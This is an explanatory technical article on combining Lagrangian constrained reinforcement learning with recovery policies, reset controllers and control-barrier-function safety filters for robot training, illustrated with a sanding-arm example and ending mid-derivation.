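# Combining Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning with recovery policies and runtime safety filters during robot training

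## Why would a robot need both a Lagrangian learner and a mechanism that intervenes?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the damage the robot may do. On a physical robot, those limits matter from the start of training because mistakes can cause real damage. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to clean up and put the carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

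Engineers have two ways to keep a robot within limits. Lagrangian methods penalize each unit of damage and adjust the penalty until average damage is within a set limit. Intervening mechanisms check the robot's actions as it moves and replace dangerous ones before the motors carry them out.

Suppose a mobile arm (a robot arm on a wheeled base) is learning to sand a wooden panel next to a wall. Pressing harder sands faster but wears out the tool and the joints, so the owner sets a budget for contact force. The arm must also never hit the wall.

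### Putting a price on force

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the arm's joint angles, the position of its base, its force reading), a set of actions (motor commands), a probability law for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states. The policy that the robot learns in pursuit of the task reward is the task policy, and its expected return is

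$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, a cost $c_t$, and a cost budget $d$. The expected cumulative cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as the expected return $J(\pi)$, with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$. The problem is then to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$. In the arm example, the cost at each step is the number of newtons by which contact force exceeds a comfortable level, and the budget is 25 units per episode, ignoring the discount to keep the sums simple.

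Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The number $\lambda\ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. The learner does not know the right price in advance, so it searches for it. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, measures the average cost $\hat{J}_C$, and updates

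$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_{\text{old}}+K_I\,(\hat{J}_C-d)\big),$$

where $K_I$ is a step size. Then it improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and repeats. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can absorb this change, which explains much of the method's popularity.

### Why the price arrives late

Suppose the arm starts with $\lambda=0$ and a step size of 0.01, and its first batch of episodes averages a force cost of 65. The multiplier rises to 0.40. The next two batches cost 55 and 40, and the multiplier rises to 0.70 and then 0.85. The fourth batch costs 25, exactly on budget. The arm had to exceed its budget in the first three batches to get there, because the multiplier rises only when the measured cost is over budget. Training could start with a high multiplier instead, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025)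 notes that learning may then be too slow.

After the fourth batch, the multiplier is at its highest even though the cost has returned to the budget, so the policy keeps moving away from pressing hard. If the next two batches cost 15 and 10, the multiplier falls to 0.75 and then 0.60, pressing hard becomes worthwhile again, and the cost can swing back over the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this swing with control theory. Leaving aside the floor at zero, the multiplier is a running sum of past excess cost. That makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller makes the quantity it regulates oscillate. The multiplier then trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw in their own training runs.

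The mathematics is easiest to see in a simplified problem: minimise a loss $f(x)$ over policy parameters $x$, subject to $g(x)=0$, where $g$ plays the part of excess cost. Gradient descent on $x$ together with $\dot\lambda=\alpha g$ gives

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. When friction is weak, the weight overshoots its resting point and swings. Adding $\beta$ times the current violation to the multiplier changes the friction to $A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$. The extra friction is never negative in any direction, so it can damp the swing but not amplify it.

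That result motivates the PID Lagrangian method, after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in industry. With $\Delta=\hat J_C-d$, the new rule is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, with a floor at zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement (zero if cost fell). The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term can act before there is any excess. For example, if the arm's force cost jumps from 10 to 20 under its budget of 25, $\partial$ is 10, and a large enough $K_D$ penalizes force while the arm is still within its limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the classical method.

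Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks whose robots range from a simple point to a twelve-jointed quadruped. Proportional control damped most of the oscillations. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and reduced the robot's reward. Derivative control removed the overshoot. Later work has qualified these results, which were strong for 2020. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and classical multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026), which tested several constraints at once, found only a narrow range of gains that tracked the limits steadily. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured violations throughout training on two simulated tasks. With PPO, a widely used policy-learning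 algorithm, the classical multiplier had violation rates of 68% and 81%, and the PID version 62% and 72%. The paper's own method, which estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, still had rates of 42% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned the baselines as well as possible.

### What no multiplier can promise

A perfectly damped multiplier would hold the arm's average force cost at 25, but the budget limits only that average. Nine episodes at 15 and one at 115 also average 25. In the training records in *Saute RL*, the PID multiplier had a mean safety cost of about 14 on a simulated car task, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83. The classical multiplier had a slightly higher mean, about 17, but its worst hundredth was milder, at 64 or more. This may be tolerable for tool wear, but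 not for the wall. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to constrained MDPs mainly because a policy can satisfy its budget and still fail catastrophically on a single run.

If the Lagrangian learner also handles collisions, even a very small budget of one collision per hundred episodes permits 50 crashes over 5,000 training episodes. Collisions this rare are also hard to measure reliably. If the true rate is one in a hundred, about four in five batches of twenty episodes will contain no collisions, and the multiplier will drift down after each of those batches.

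A budget of zero makes things worse because measured cost cannot be negative, so the update rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) gives this growth as the reason standard Lagrangian methods can become numerically unstable near a zero threshold. Stooke and colleagues stabilise large multipliers by dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$, but at $\lambda=99$ that leaves the reward with 1% of the weight, which gives the arm little incentive to sand.

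Timing is another reason to add a mechanism that intervenes. In the quadruped run for which Stooke and colleagues plot individual updates, 500 updates span 7 million simulated steps, or about 14,000 steps per update. A real arm taking ten control steps a second would need 23 minutes to collect the experience for one such update, but it can hit a wall in under a second. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) both say that methods of this family typically offer their assurances once learning has converged, rather than during training.

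### Mechanisms that act before the violation

A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the robot is close to violating a constraint and steers it back to safer states. The task policy controls the robot while the estimated risk is low. When the arm's base rolls too close to the wall, the recovery policy backs it away and then returns control to the task policy. Recovery RL, an algorithm by Thananjeyan and colleagues, learns both the recovery policy and the risk estimate.

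A safety filter checks every action at runtime, passes safe actions unchanged, and corrects or replaces the others. It can correct an action without handing control to another controller. For example, a filter on the arm might remove only the part of the base's velocity that points at the wall and leave the motion along the panel unchanged. Some filters simulate the robot's motion a short way ahead. Others compute in advance the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe, and keep it inside that set. Another common type uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a known safe region.

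A reset controller returns the robot to a starting region so that it can try again. It usually runs after an attempt, but it can also step in before a failure. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a reset controller alongside the task policy and let it veto actions. If the estimated prospects of getting back after an action were too poor, the reset controller took over before the robot could act. Such a veto would keep the arm from driving into a gap between panel and wall that it could not reverse out of.

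With all these mechanisms, the action the task policy outputs (the proposed action) can differ from the one the robot carries out (the executed action). An intervention is any step at which a safety mechanism makes them differ. The task policy and that mechanism together form the composite policy, which controls the robot. Suppose the arm's task policy proposes moving towards the wall at 0.4 metres per second and the filter limits the speed to 0.1. The next state, the reward and the force reading all result from the executed speed of 0.1. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that this mismatch between proposed and executed actions can bias the learner's gradients and make it harder to tell which action produced which result.

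### Who handles what

A mechanism that intervenes can keep the arm off the wall, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a budget for total force over an episode. No single press breaks that kind of limit, so a check on one action at a time has no clear rule for which presses to block. A fixed cap on force at every step would be enforceable, but it would rule out the short hard press that a rough patch needs, even when plenty of the budget is left. Control-based methods also usually rely on accurate models or hand-made functions, according to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they can make exploration overly cautious. Distance to a wall is fairly easy to sense and predict. Wear on a sanding tool is much harder to model, but the learner only has to measure it.

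The Lagrangian learner can therefore handle soft costs, which are quantities that the robot may exceed at times if their average stays within budget, such as energy, wear or moderate contact force. The intervening mechanism handles hard constraints, which are conditions that the robot must never break, such as not falling and not colliding. Sometimes both use the same sensor. For example, the learner can penalise moderate forces on the arm while a filter blocks any force large enough to snap the wrist. Even when a constraint is hard, a filter may fail to enforce it if its model is wrong or if no safe action exists when it has to intervene.

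Kushwaha and Biron recommend much the same arrangement, with hard filters at execution time and soft shaping of the objective during training. They reserve hard safety for cases where one violation would be catastrophic, and consider soft safety suitable for preferences, recoverable lapses, and exploration in simulation. The simulation case does not apply to a robot training on hardware. Their recommendation is a sensible design argument, but it has not yet been confirmed by measurement. It rests on reading separate studies side by side, and they say that differences in benchmarks, constraints and metrics generally rule out a direct numerical comparison.

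A true hybrid has both an adaptive Lagrange multiplier in the learner and a mechanism that can change the executed action. Kushwaha and Biron describe one such design, by Zhao and colleagues, which trains with Lagrangian losses and uses a backup controller when the learned policy has no valid safe action. But they also use "hybrid" for a barrier filter that tolerates penalised violations when no fully safe action exists, and for a critic that models continuous time inside a discrete-time learner. Neither usage implies a multiplier. Many designs that intervene don't have one either. In Recovery RL the task policy optimises the task reward alone, and *Leave no Trace* relies on its reset controller. The distinction affects how far a result carries over. A success for Recovery RL is evidence that intervention works, but it doesn't show how a multiplier behaves when another controller keeps changing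 the actions it is meant to penalise.

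## How does Recovery RL decide when to take over, and did it beat Lagrangian methods?

Recovery RL's task policy optimizes only the task reward, so safety during training depends on the recovery policy, which takes over whenever a learned risk estimate for the proposed action is too high. Thananjeyan and colleagues use Lagrangian methods only as baselines in their experiments.

Recovery RL still treats the problem as a constrained MDP. The cost is 1 in any state that violates a constraint and 0 elsewhere. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose estimated risk from the starting state is at or below a threshold.

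### Violating constraints on purpose

Recovery RL starts from recorded violations so that it can estimate danger before the robot's first trial. The recordings can come from other tasks the robot has done in the same surroundings, or people can produce them deliberately, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. For tasks with obstacles, they placed the robot at various points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must pull one block from a group without toppling any, they steered the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its commands once it was close.

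The robot doesn't have to succeed at anything in the recordings. Producing them deliberately lets someone control how the violations happen. In the first version of their paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of gently tipping over a glass, so that the robot doesn't have to learn by knocking it off the table. The owner of the sanding arm might roll its base slowly into a padded section of wall.

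Each recorded step, or transition, contains a state, the executed action, the next state and a label for whether a constraint was broken. The algorithm uses these transitions to pretrain the recovery policy and the safety critic, a network that estimates risk.

### What the safety critic measures

The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, given a state and an action. It satisfies the recursion

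$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the current state violates a constraint, $c_t=1$ and the score is 1. The factor $(1-c_t)$ removes the future term, because a violation ends the episode. In any other state, the score is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the expected score one step later. The next action in that expectation comes from the composite policy, because that policy controls the robot.

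The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is separate from the discount on reward. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ were 1, the score would be the probability of ever violating a constraint. Lower values give less weight to violations further in the future.

Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion on batches of transitions. A slowly updated copy of the network computes the right-hand side, which keeps the target more stable. The algorithm also trains two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates to guard against underestimating risk.

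One of the simulated tasks, Navigation 1, shows how the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ works. A point moves across a plane to a goal and must not hit an obstacle. The settings are $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.3$. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead has a score of $0.8^k$:

- Five steps ahead, the score is $0.8^5\approx0.33$, which is above 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over.
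- Six steps ahead, the score is $0.8^6\approx0.26$, so the task policy keeps control.

The score combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would come, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a collision. A 50% chance of a collision two steps ahead scores 0.32 and triggers a takeover, while a 90% chance five steps ahead scores just under 0.3 and does not.

Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warning. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic over their navigation tasks, higher values spread the risk more gradually around the obstacles, but the highest values spread it over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

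The table below lists their settings and the offline data for each task. The simulation settings are for model-based recovery and the robot settings are for model-free recovery, two variants explained later. The warning column is calculated from the settings, as in the Navigation 1 example.

| Task | $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Earliest takeover before a certain violation | Offline transitions | Of which violating |
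|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Object Extraction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 20,000 | 363 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 20,000 | 896 |
| Image Maze | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Physical robot, obstacle avoidance | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 6,000 | 649 |

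### The switch and the two buffers

The threshold divides all pairs of states and actions into a safe set, with scores at or below $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, and a recovery set, with scores above it. At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the algorithm looks up its score:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

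Because the test includes the action, the recovery policy can step in while the robot is still in a safe state. Suppose the sanding arm is near the wall. Proposing to slide along the panel might score 0.1 and proposing to roll towards the wall 0.6, so only the second triggers a takeover. With a simpler critic that scored states alone, the takeover would not happen until the arm had reached a dangerous position. A takeover has no minimum length, because the task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals falls in the safe set.

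The algorithm then stores the step in two buffers. The task buffer holds the state, the proposed action, the next state and the reward. The recovery buffer holds the state, the executed action, the next state and the cost. It already contains the offline data when training begins. The task policy therefore trains on relabelled transitions, which record the action it proposed even when the robot executed a different one.

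All components continue to train online. After each step, the algorithm updates the task policy from the task buffer and the safety critic from the recovery buffer. It also updates a model-free recovery policy after each step, but a model-based one only at the end of the episode.

On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe how this works in the Maze task. At first, the task policy doesn't account for the walls and keeps heading straight for the goal, while the recovery policy keeps pulling it back, so the robot moves back and forth. Later, the task policy learns to get around the walls with occasional help from the recovery policy, and by the end of training it needs very little.

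### Two ways to recover

Model-free recovery uses a network that outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the network by gradient descent so that the critic's score for that action falls:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rec}}}\;Q_{\text{risk}}\big(s,\pi_{\text{rec}}(s)\big).$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a deterministic network because they did not want the recovery policy to explore widely. The network takes little compute to run, but it depends heavily on the critic. If the critic wrongly gives a dangerous action a low risk score, gradient descent will move the recovery policy towards that action.

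Model-based recovery plans instead. It learns a model of how the robot moves, predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total risk over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\min_{a_t,\ldots,a_{t+H}}\;\sum_{i=0}^{H}Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i}).$$

Here $\hat s_{t+i}$ is a predicted state. For tasks without images, the planner samples 400 sequences, keeps the 40 best and searches again near them, for five rounds in all. It then executes the first action and plans again at the next step. The horizon ranged from 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task. For tasks with camera images, the model compresses each image into a short vector and predicts how that vector will change.

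### The comparison in simulation

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested both variants on the six simulated tasks in the table. In three navigation tasks, the robot receives its position. In a fourth, Image Maze, it receives camera images instead. In the two Object Extraction tasks, a gripper has to lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. The harder version adds another arm that sweeps in and out of the workspace.

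They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five constrained ones:

- Lagrangian relaxation (LR) applies an adaptive multiplier to the safety critic's score.
- RCPO uses the same multiplier update but subtracts the priced risk from the reward.
- SQRL adds a filter on actions to LR, which makes it a true hybrid.
- RSPO lowers its multiplier to zero on a fixed schedule.
- Reward Penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each violation.

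All methods trained their task policies with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. Every method with a safety critic started from the same offline data. Each method ran with ten random seeds, and each baseline used the best penalty setting that Thananjeyan and colleagues found for the task.

Their measure of success was the ratio

$$\frac{1+\text{task successes so far}}{1+\text{violations so far}},$$

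where the added ones avoid division by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the best rival, depending on the task. Both variants won clearly on the navigation tasks, including Image Maze. On the Object Extraction tasks only the model-based variant did, and the model-free variant was well behind it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

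These figures are smaller than those in the October 2020 version of Recovery RL, which used three seeds and claimed 2 to 80 times in simulation. The May 2021 revision used ten seeds and reported the lower range. The project page still shows the older figures.

### The surgical robot

The physical trials used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The arm started from one of two positions and had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policies' only input was a small colour image from an overhead camera. A separate network detected collisions from the motor currents and joint positions.

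Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues drove the arm towards the nearest obstacle from random positions and recorded 6,000 transitions, 649 of which violated constraints. They then ran each method three times. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about 3 times that of the next best method.

The hardware trial compared Recovery RL with only LR and the unconstrained learner, far fewer methods than in simulation, so it doesn't show how Recovery RL would compare on hardware with SQRL, RCPO or a simple fixed penalty. It also used only model-free recovery, which had struggled on the simulated manipulation tasks. The unconstrained learner was a weak baseline because it never made progress from the harder starting position. The useful comparison is therefore between Recovery RL and one Lagrangian method, LR, with three runs each.

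A second task on the same robot replaced the obstacles with an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace that the tip had to avoid. The critic trained on 10,000 offline transitions, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than both comparison methods. This was the only robot task in the first version of the paper, which claimed a 12-fold advantage. The later drop to 3-fold therefore accompanied a change of task, and doesn't mean that repeating the same experiment gave a weaker result.

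### How much the offline data matters

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on the Object Extraction task. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining the critic and recovery policy, but far less when both were pretrained and then frozen. Performance also dropped sharply without relabelling, and the robot rarely completed the task.

Having some offline data mattered more than having a lot of it. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance fell substantially only with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common as in the full set, 1,000 transitions would include only about 18 of them. This is encouraging when collecting violations means damaging equipment, but the result comes from one simulated task.

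Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) went further with frozen recovery in *Failure-Aware RL*. They trained a robot arm to push fragile objects and kept the recovery policy fixed throughout online training because they had too little failure data to keep adjusting it safely. They also replaced the long-range critic with a learned model that predicts violations over the next few steps. They report that their method cut failures needing human help by 73.1% on average in real-world training. The method still needs recordings of failures and demonstrations of how to escape near-failures.

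Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied the settings on Object Extraction. LR, RCPO and Reward Penalty were fairly sensitive to the size of the penalty. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ fixed, Recovery RL had few violations over a range of thresholds without losing much task performance. Across tasks, however, they chose discounts from 0.50 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35, so Recovery RL would probably still need tuning for a new robot.

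### Which violations got through

Recovery RL can violate a constraint in three ways. The critic may fail to detect the danger, which leaves the task policy in control. It may detect the danger too late for any controller to avoid it. Or it may detect the danger in time, but the recovery policy may still fail to avoid it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in Object Extraction, the recovery policy was active during 95% of violations with model-free recovery and 98% with model-based recovery. The critic had detected nearly all of these dangers, but the robot still did not avoid them. These percentages don't distinguish late takeovers from poor actions by the recovery policy, because both count as violations with recovery active.

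*SafeExplorer* (2026) tests a recovery policy separately by collecting states near the intended takeover threshold from which the robot would otherwise fail, then measuring how often the policy saves it in a single attempt. In a study on a simulated two-legged walker, this catch rate predicted how useful the recovery policy was during task training, while the policy's score in its own training did not. If a recovery policy has a high catch rate near the threshold but violations continue while it is in control, late detection becomes the more likely explanation.

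The physical robot's obstacle task showed the reverse of the pattern in Object Extraction, with no violations happening while the recovery policy was active. The critic missed every violation and never triggered the recovery policy, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. That is reasonable for Object Extraction, but the critic would not have called a supervisor before any of the physical robot's collisions.

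The task with the moving obstacle fell in between, with recovery active for 55% of violations in the model-free variant and 27% in the model-based one. A sweeping arm is harder to anticipate than a fixed wall, and the critic's training data, largely a person's deliberate mistakes, may have included few of the relevant situations.

### Does the advantage over Lagrangian methods hold up?

The ratio gives a score of 10 both to a robot with 99 successes and 9 violations and to a much safer but much less useful robot with 9 successes and no violations. It is also very sensitive when violations are rare, because the first violation cuts it in half. Recovery RL had almost no violations in the first two navigation tasks, so large multiples there can depend on a few events.

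Thananjeyan and colleagues published separate counts of successes and violations, which answer part of this objection. Recovery RL had about as many successes as the next best method, or more, on every simulated task except Object Extraction with the moving obstacle. Where another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL had more successes. It was usually among the best on both measures, but it did not lead on both in every task.

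The tuning is a less obvious problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ for Recovery RL first, then used the same values for the baselines so that every method would train its critic in the same way. That is a good reason to share $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which appears in the critic's recursion, but a weaker reason to share $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, which doesn't appear there and has a different meaning in each method. In Recovery RL, an $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.3 is the score at which the recovery policy takes over. In LR, it is the average risk at which the multiplier stops rising, so the policy may settle there. A value that works well for triggering recovery may therefore allow far too much risk in LR.

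The baselines' starting multipliers could offset some of this. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned them heavily, with values for LR between 10 and 5,000, but they don't report how LR would have performed with a stricter limit of its own. The result is good evidence that Recovery RL beat these implementations, but weaker evidence that it beats Lagrangian methods in general.

The ratio also leaves out the violations in the offline data. Recovery RL and LR had the same recordings, so this doesn't favour Recovery RL, but it matters to someone deciding whether to use either method on a real robot. The 649 violating transitions on the da Vinci arm came from deliberate contact with the obstacles before the count began. Such contact is acceptable with a padded wall or a plastic block, but for a robot that must never fall down a staircase, people would need a simulator, a safe imitation of the fall or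 recordings of earlier accidents.

Other researchers have had less success with Recovery RL. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with an adaptive Lagrangian method on two simulated driving tasks. On a task with a speed limit, Recovery RL broke the limit on 43% of steps and the Lagrangian method on 6%, although Recovery RL earned somewhat more reward. In simulated traffic, Recovery RL collided or drove off the road on 5% of steps and the Lagrangian method on 2%. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the safety critic were probably the main cause of Recovery RL's worse safety results.

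Their version differed from the original in ways that would make such errors more likely. It had no offline pretraining, only a warm-up period in which the critic trained without intervening. Episodes continued after a violation, because ending them early had stopped the cars from learning to drive. With a discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, a violation that was certain to happen would trigger a takeover up to 229 steps ahead, compared with 8 or fewer in the original settings. The experiment is a poor replication of Recovery RL as designed, but it shows that the ranking can reverse without offline data, which fits the pretraining ablation.

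*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which presents a competing method, tested Recovery RL using the original code with pretraining. The offline data included 20,000 transitions from random actions and 20,000 from a policy that was already safe. Recovery RL did not reach a reasonably high reward at the chosen settings, although on one task it visited high-reward states after about 400 episodes and had few violations from then on. Plain SAC with a fixed penalty did better. The paper suggests this was because its version of SAC adjusted its randomness automatically during training, so the difference may have little to do with safety mechanisms. The offline data also lacked the deliberate drives into obstacles that Thananjeyan and colleagues used.

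The most informative later test is on hardware. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. They ran each method for three three-hour sessions. One method used the same critic recursion and switching rule as Recovery RL, with a recovery policy trained beforehand on human demonstrations. It averaged 35 unsafe events per session (standard deviation 3), against 37 (standard deviation 6) for SAC with a fixed penalty on violations and 49 for plain SAC. Recovery and the penalty were effectively tied, and their final success rates were also close, at 68% and 70%. Because the penalty was fixed, this still isn't a test against an adaptive multiplier.

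Detection was again the weak point. In a separate test under familiar conditions, the ordinary critic caught only 58% of unsafe trajectories. Shithil and Liu's critic, which caught 82%, also estimates how little data it has about the current situation and hands over control if either the risk or this uncertainty is too high. In training, unsafe events fell to 15 per session and the final success rate rose to 83%. When they rearranged the cables and added unfamiliar objects, their critic's detection advantage shrank to 57% against 51%, although it also raised far fewer false alarms. Both methods used the same recovery policy, so the improvement in training came from better decisions about when to take over.

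## How do barrier filters and reset controllers stop a violation?

Recovery RL relies on a learned critic, which can miss a danger. A safety filter built on a control barrier function (CBF) instead uses a formula that an engineer can write before training and check against a model of the robot.

### A speed limit that tightens near the wall

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative elsewhere. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. By that theorem, a system always stays inside the safe region if and only if $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the region's edge.

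Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge, but a filter also has to judge actions well inside it. Some earlier methods required that $h$ never fall anywhere. That keeps the robot safe, but it also stops the robot from ever getting closer to danger than it already is. A sanding arm that started two metres from the wall could never reach a panel beside it. The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

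$$\dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha\,h(s).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ in state $s$ under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$.) This condition keeps $h$ at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

To apply the condition, the filter needs to know how each action changes $h$. The usual model of the robot is $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a$, where $f$ is the motion that happens regardless of the action and $g$ is the effect of the action. Then

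$$\dot h(s,a)=\nabla h(s)^{\top}f(s)+\nabla h(s)^{\top}g(s)\,a,$$

which is linear in $a$. The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a^{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a}\;\|a-a^{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha\,h(s).$$

This is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, and a computer can solve it fast enough to use it at every control step.

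Suppose the base of the sanding arm must stay at least 0.2 m from the wall and follows velocity commands immediately. If $D$ is its distance from the wall, the barrier is $h=D-0.2$. Let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. At 0.5 m from the wall, $h$ is 0.3 m, so it may fall at no more than $\alpha h=2\times0.3=0.6$ m/s. Since $h$ falls as fast as the base approaches the wall, the maximum approach speed is also 0.6 m/s. If the task policy proposes approaching at 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s. If the proposal also includes 0.4 m/s along the panel, the filter leaves that component unchanged because it doesn't affect $h$.

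The limit falls as the base approaches the wall, from 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m to zero at 0.2 m. A base that always moves at the limit still has 4 cm of margin left one second after passing the 0.5 m mark. A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention. With $\alpha=2$, the filter starts to slow a base approaching at 1.0 m/s when it is 0.7 m from the wall. With $\alpha=5$, the filter starts slowing it at 0.4 m, which leaves more room for exploration but requires harder braking.

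### What the guarantee depends on

Distance works as a barrier here only because the base follows velocity commands immediately. A real base has mass and takes time to stop. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a robot can be within a geometric limit when no action can prevent a later violation. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but even maximum braking can't prevent a collision.

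Suppose the arm's base can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. At 1.0 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, so from 0.5 m away it would stop only at the wall itself. The filter would demand an immediate drop to 0.6 m/s, which the motors can't deliver. A valid barrier for this base has to include stopping distance:

$$h=D-0.2-\frac{v^2}{2\times 1},$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the wall. At 0.5 m, the fastest safe speed is then about 0.77 m/s. The filter has to start slowing the base before it reaches a state from which braking would come too late.

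The dynamics model also has to be accurate. In the earlier example of a base that follows velocity commands immediately, a sloping floor might add a drift of 0.05 m/s towards the wall that the model leaves out. If the task policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the base then settles 2.5 cm inside the forbidden zone. It goes no further because the CBF condition requires it to back away when $h$ is negative. Ames and colleagues consider this return towards the safe region a practical advantage when noise or modelling errors push a robot out of it. But the filter cannot correct a distance sensor that reads 5 cm too high, so the base could stop 0.15 m from the wall without the filter detecting a violation.

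The filter must also run often enough, because the robot keeps carrying out the last command until the next one arrives. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, derived a bound for a robot that moves in steps of $\Delta t$ seconds:

$$h_k\ge(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\,h_0-\frac{\mu}{\alpha\,\Delta t}.$$

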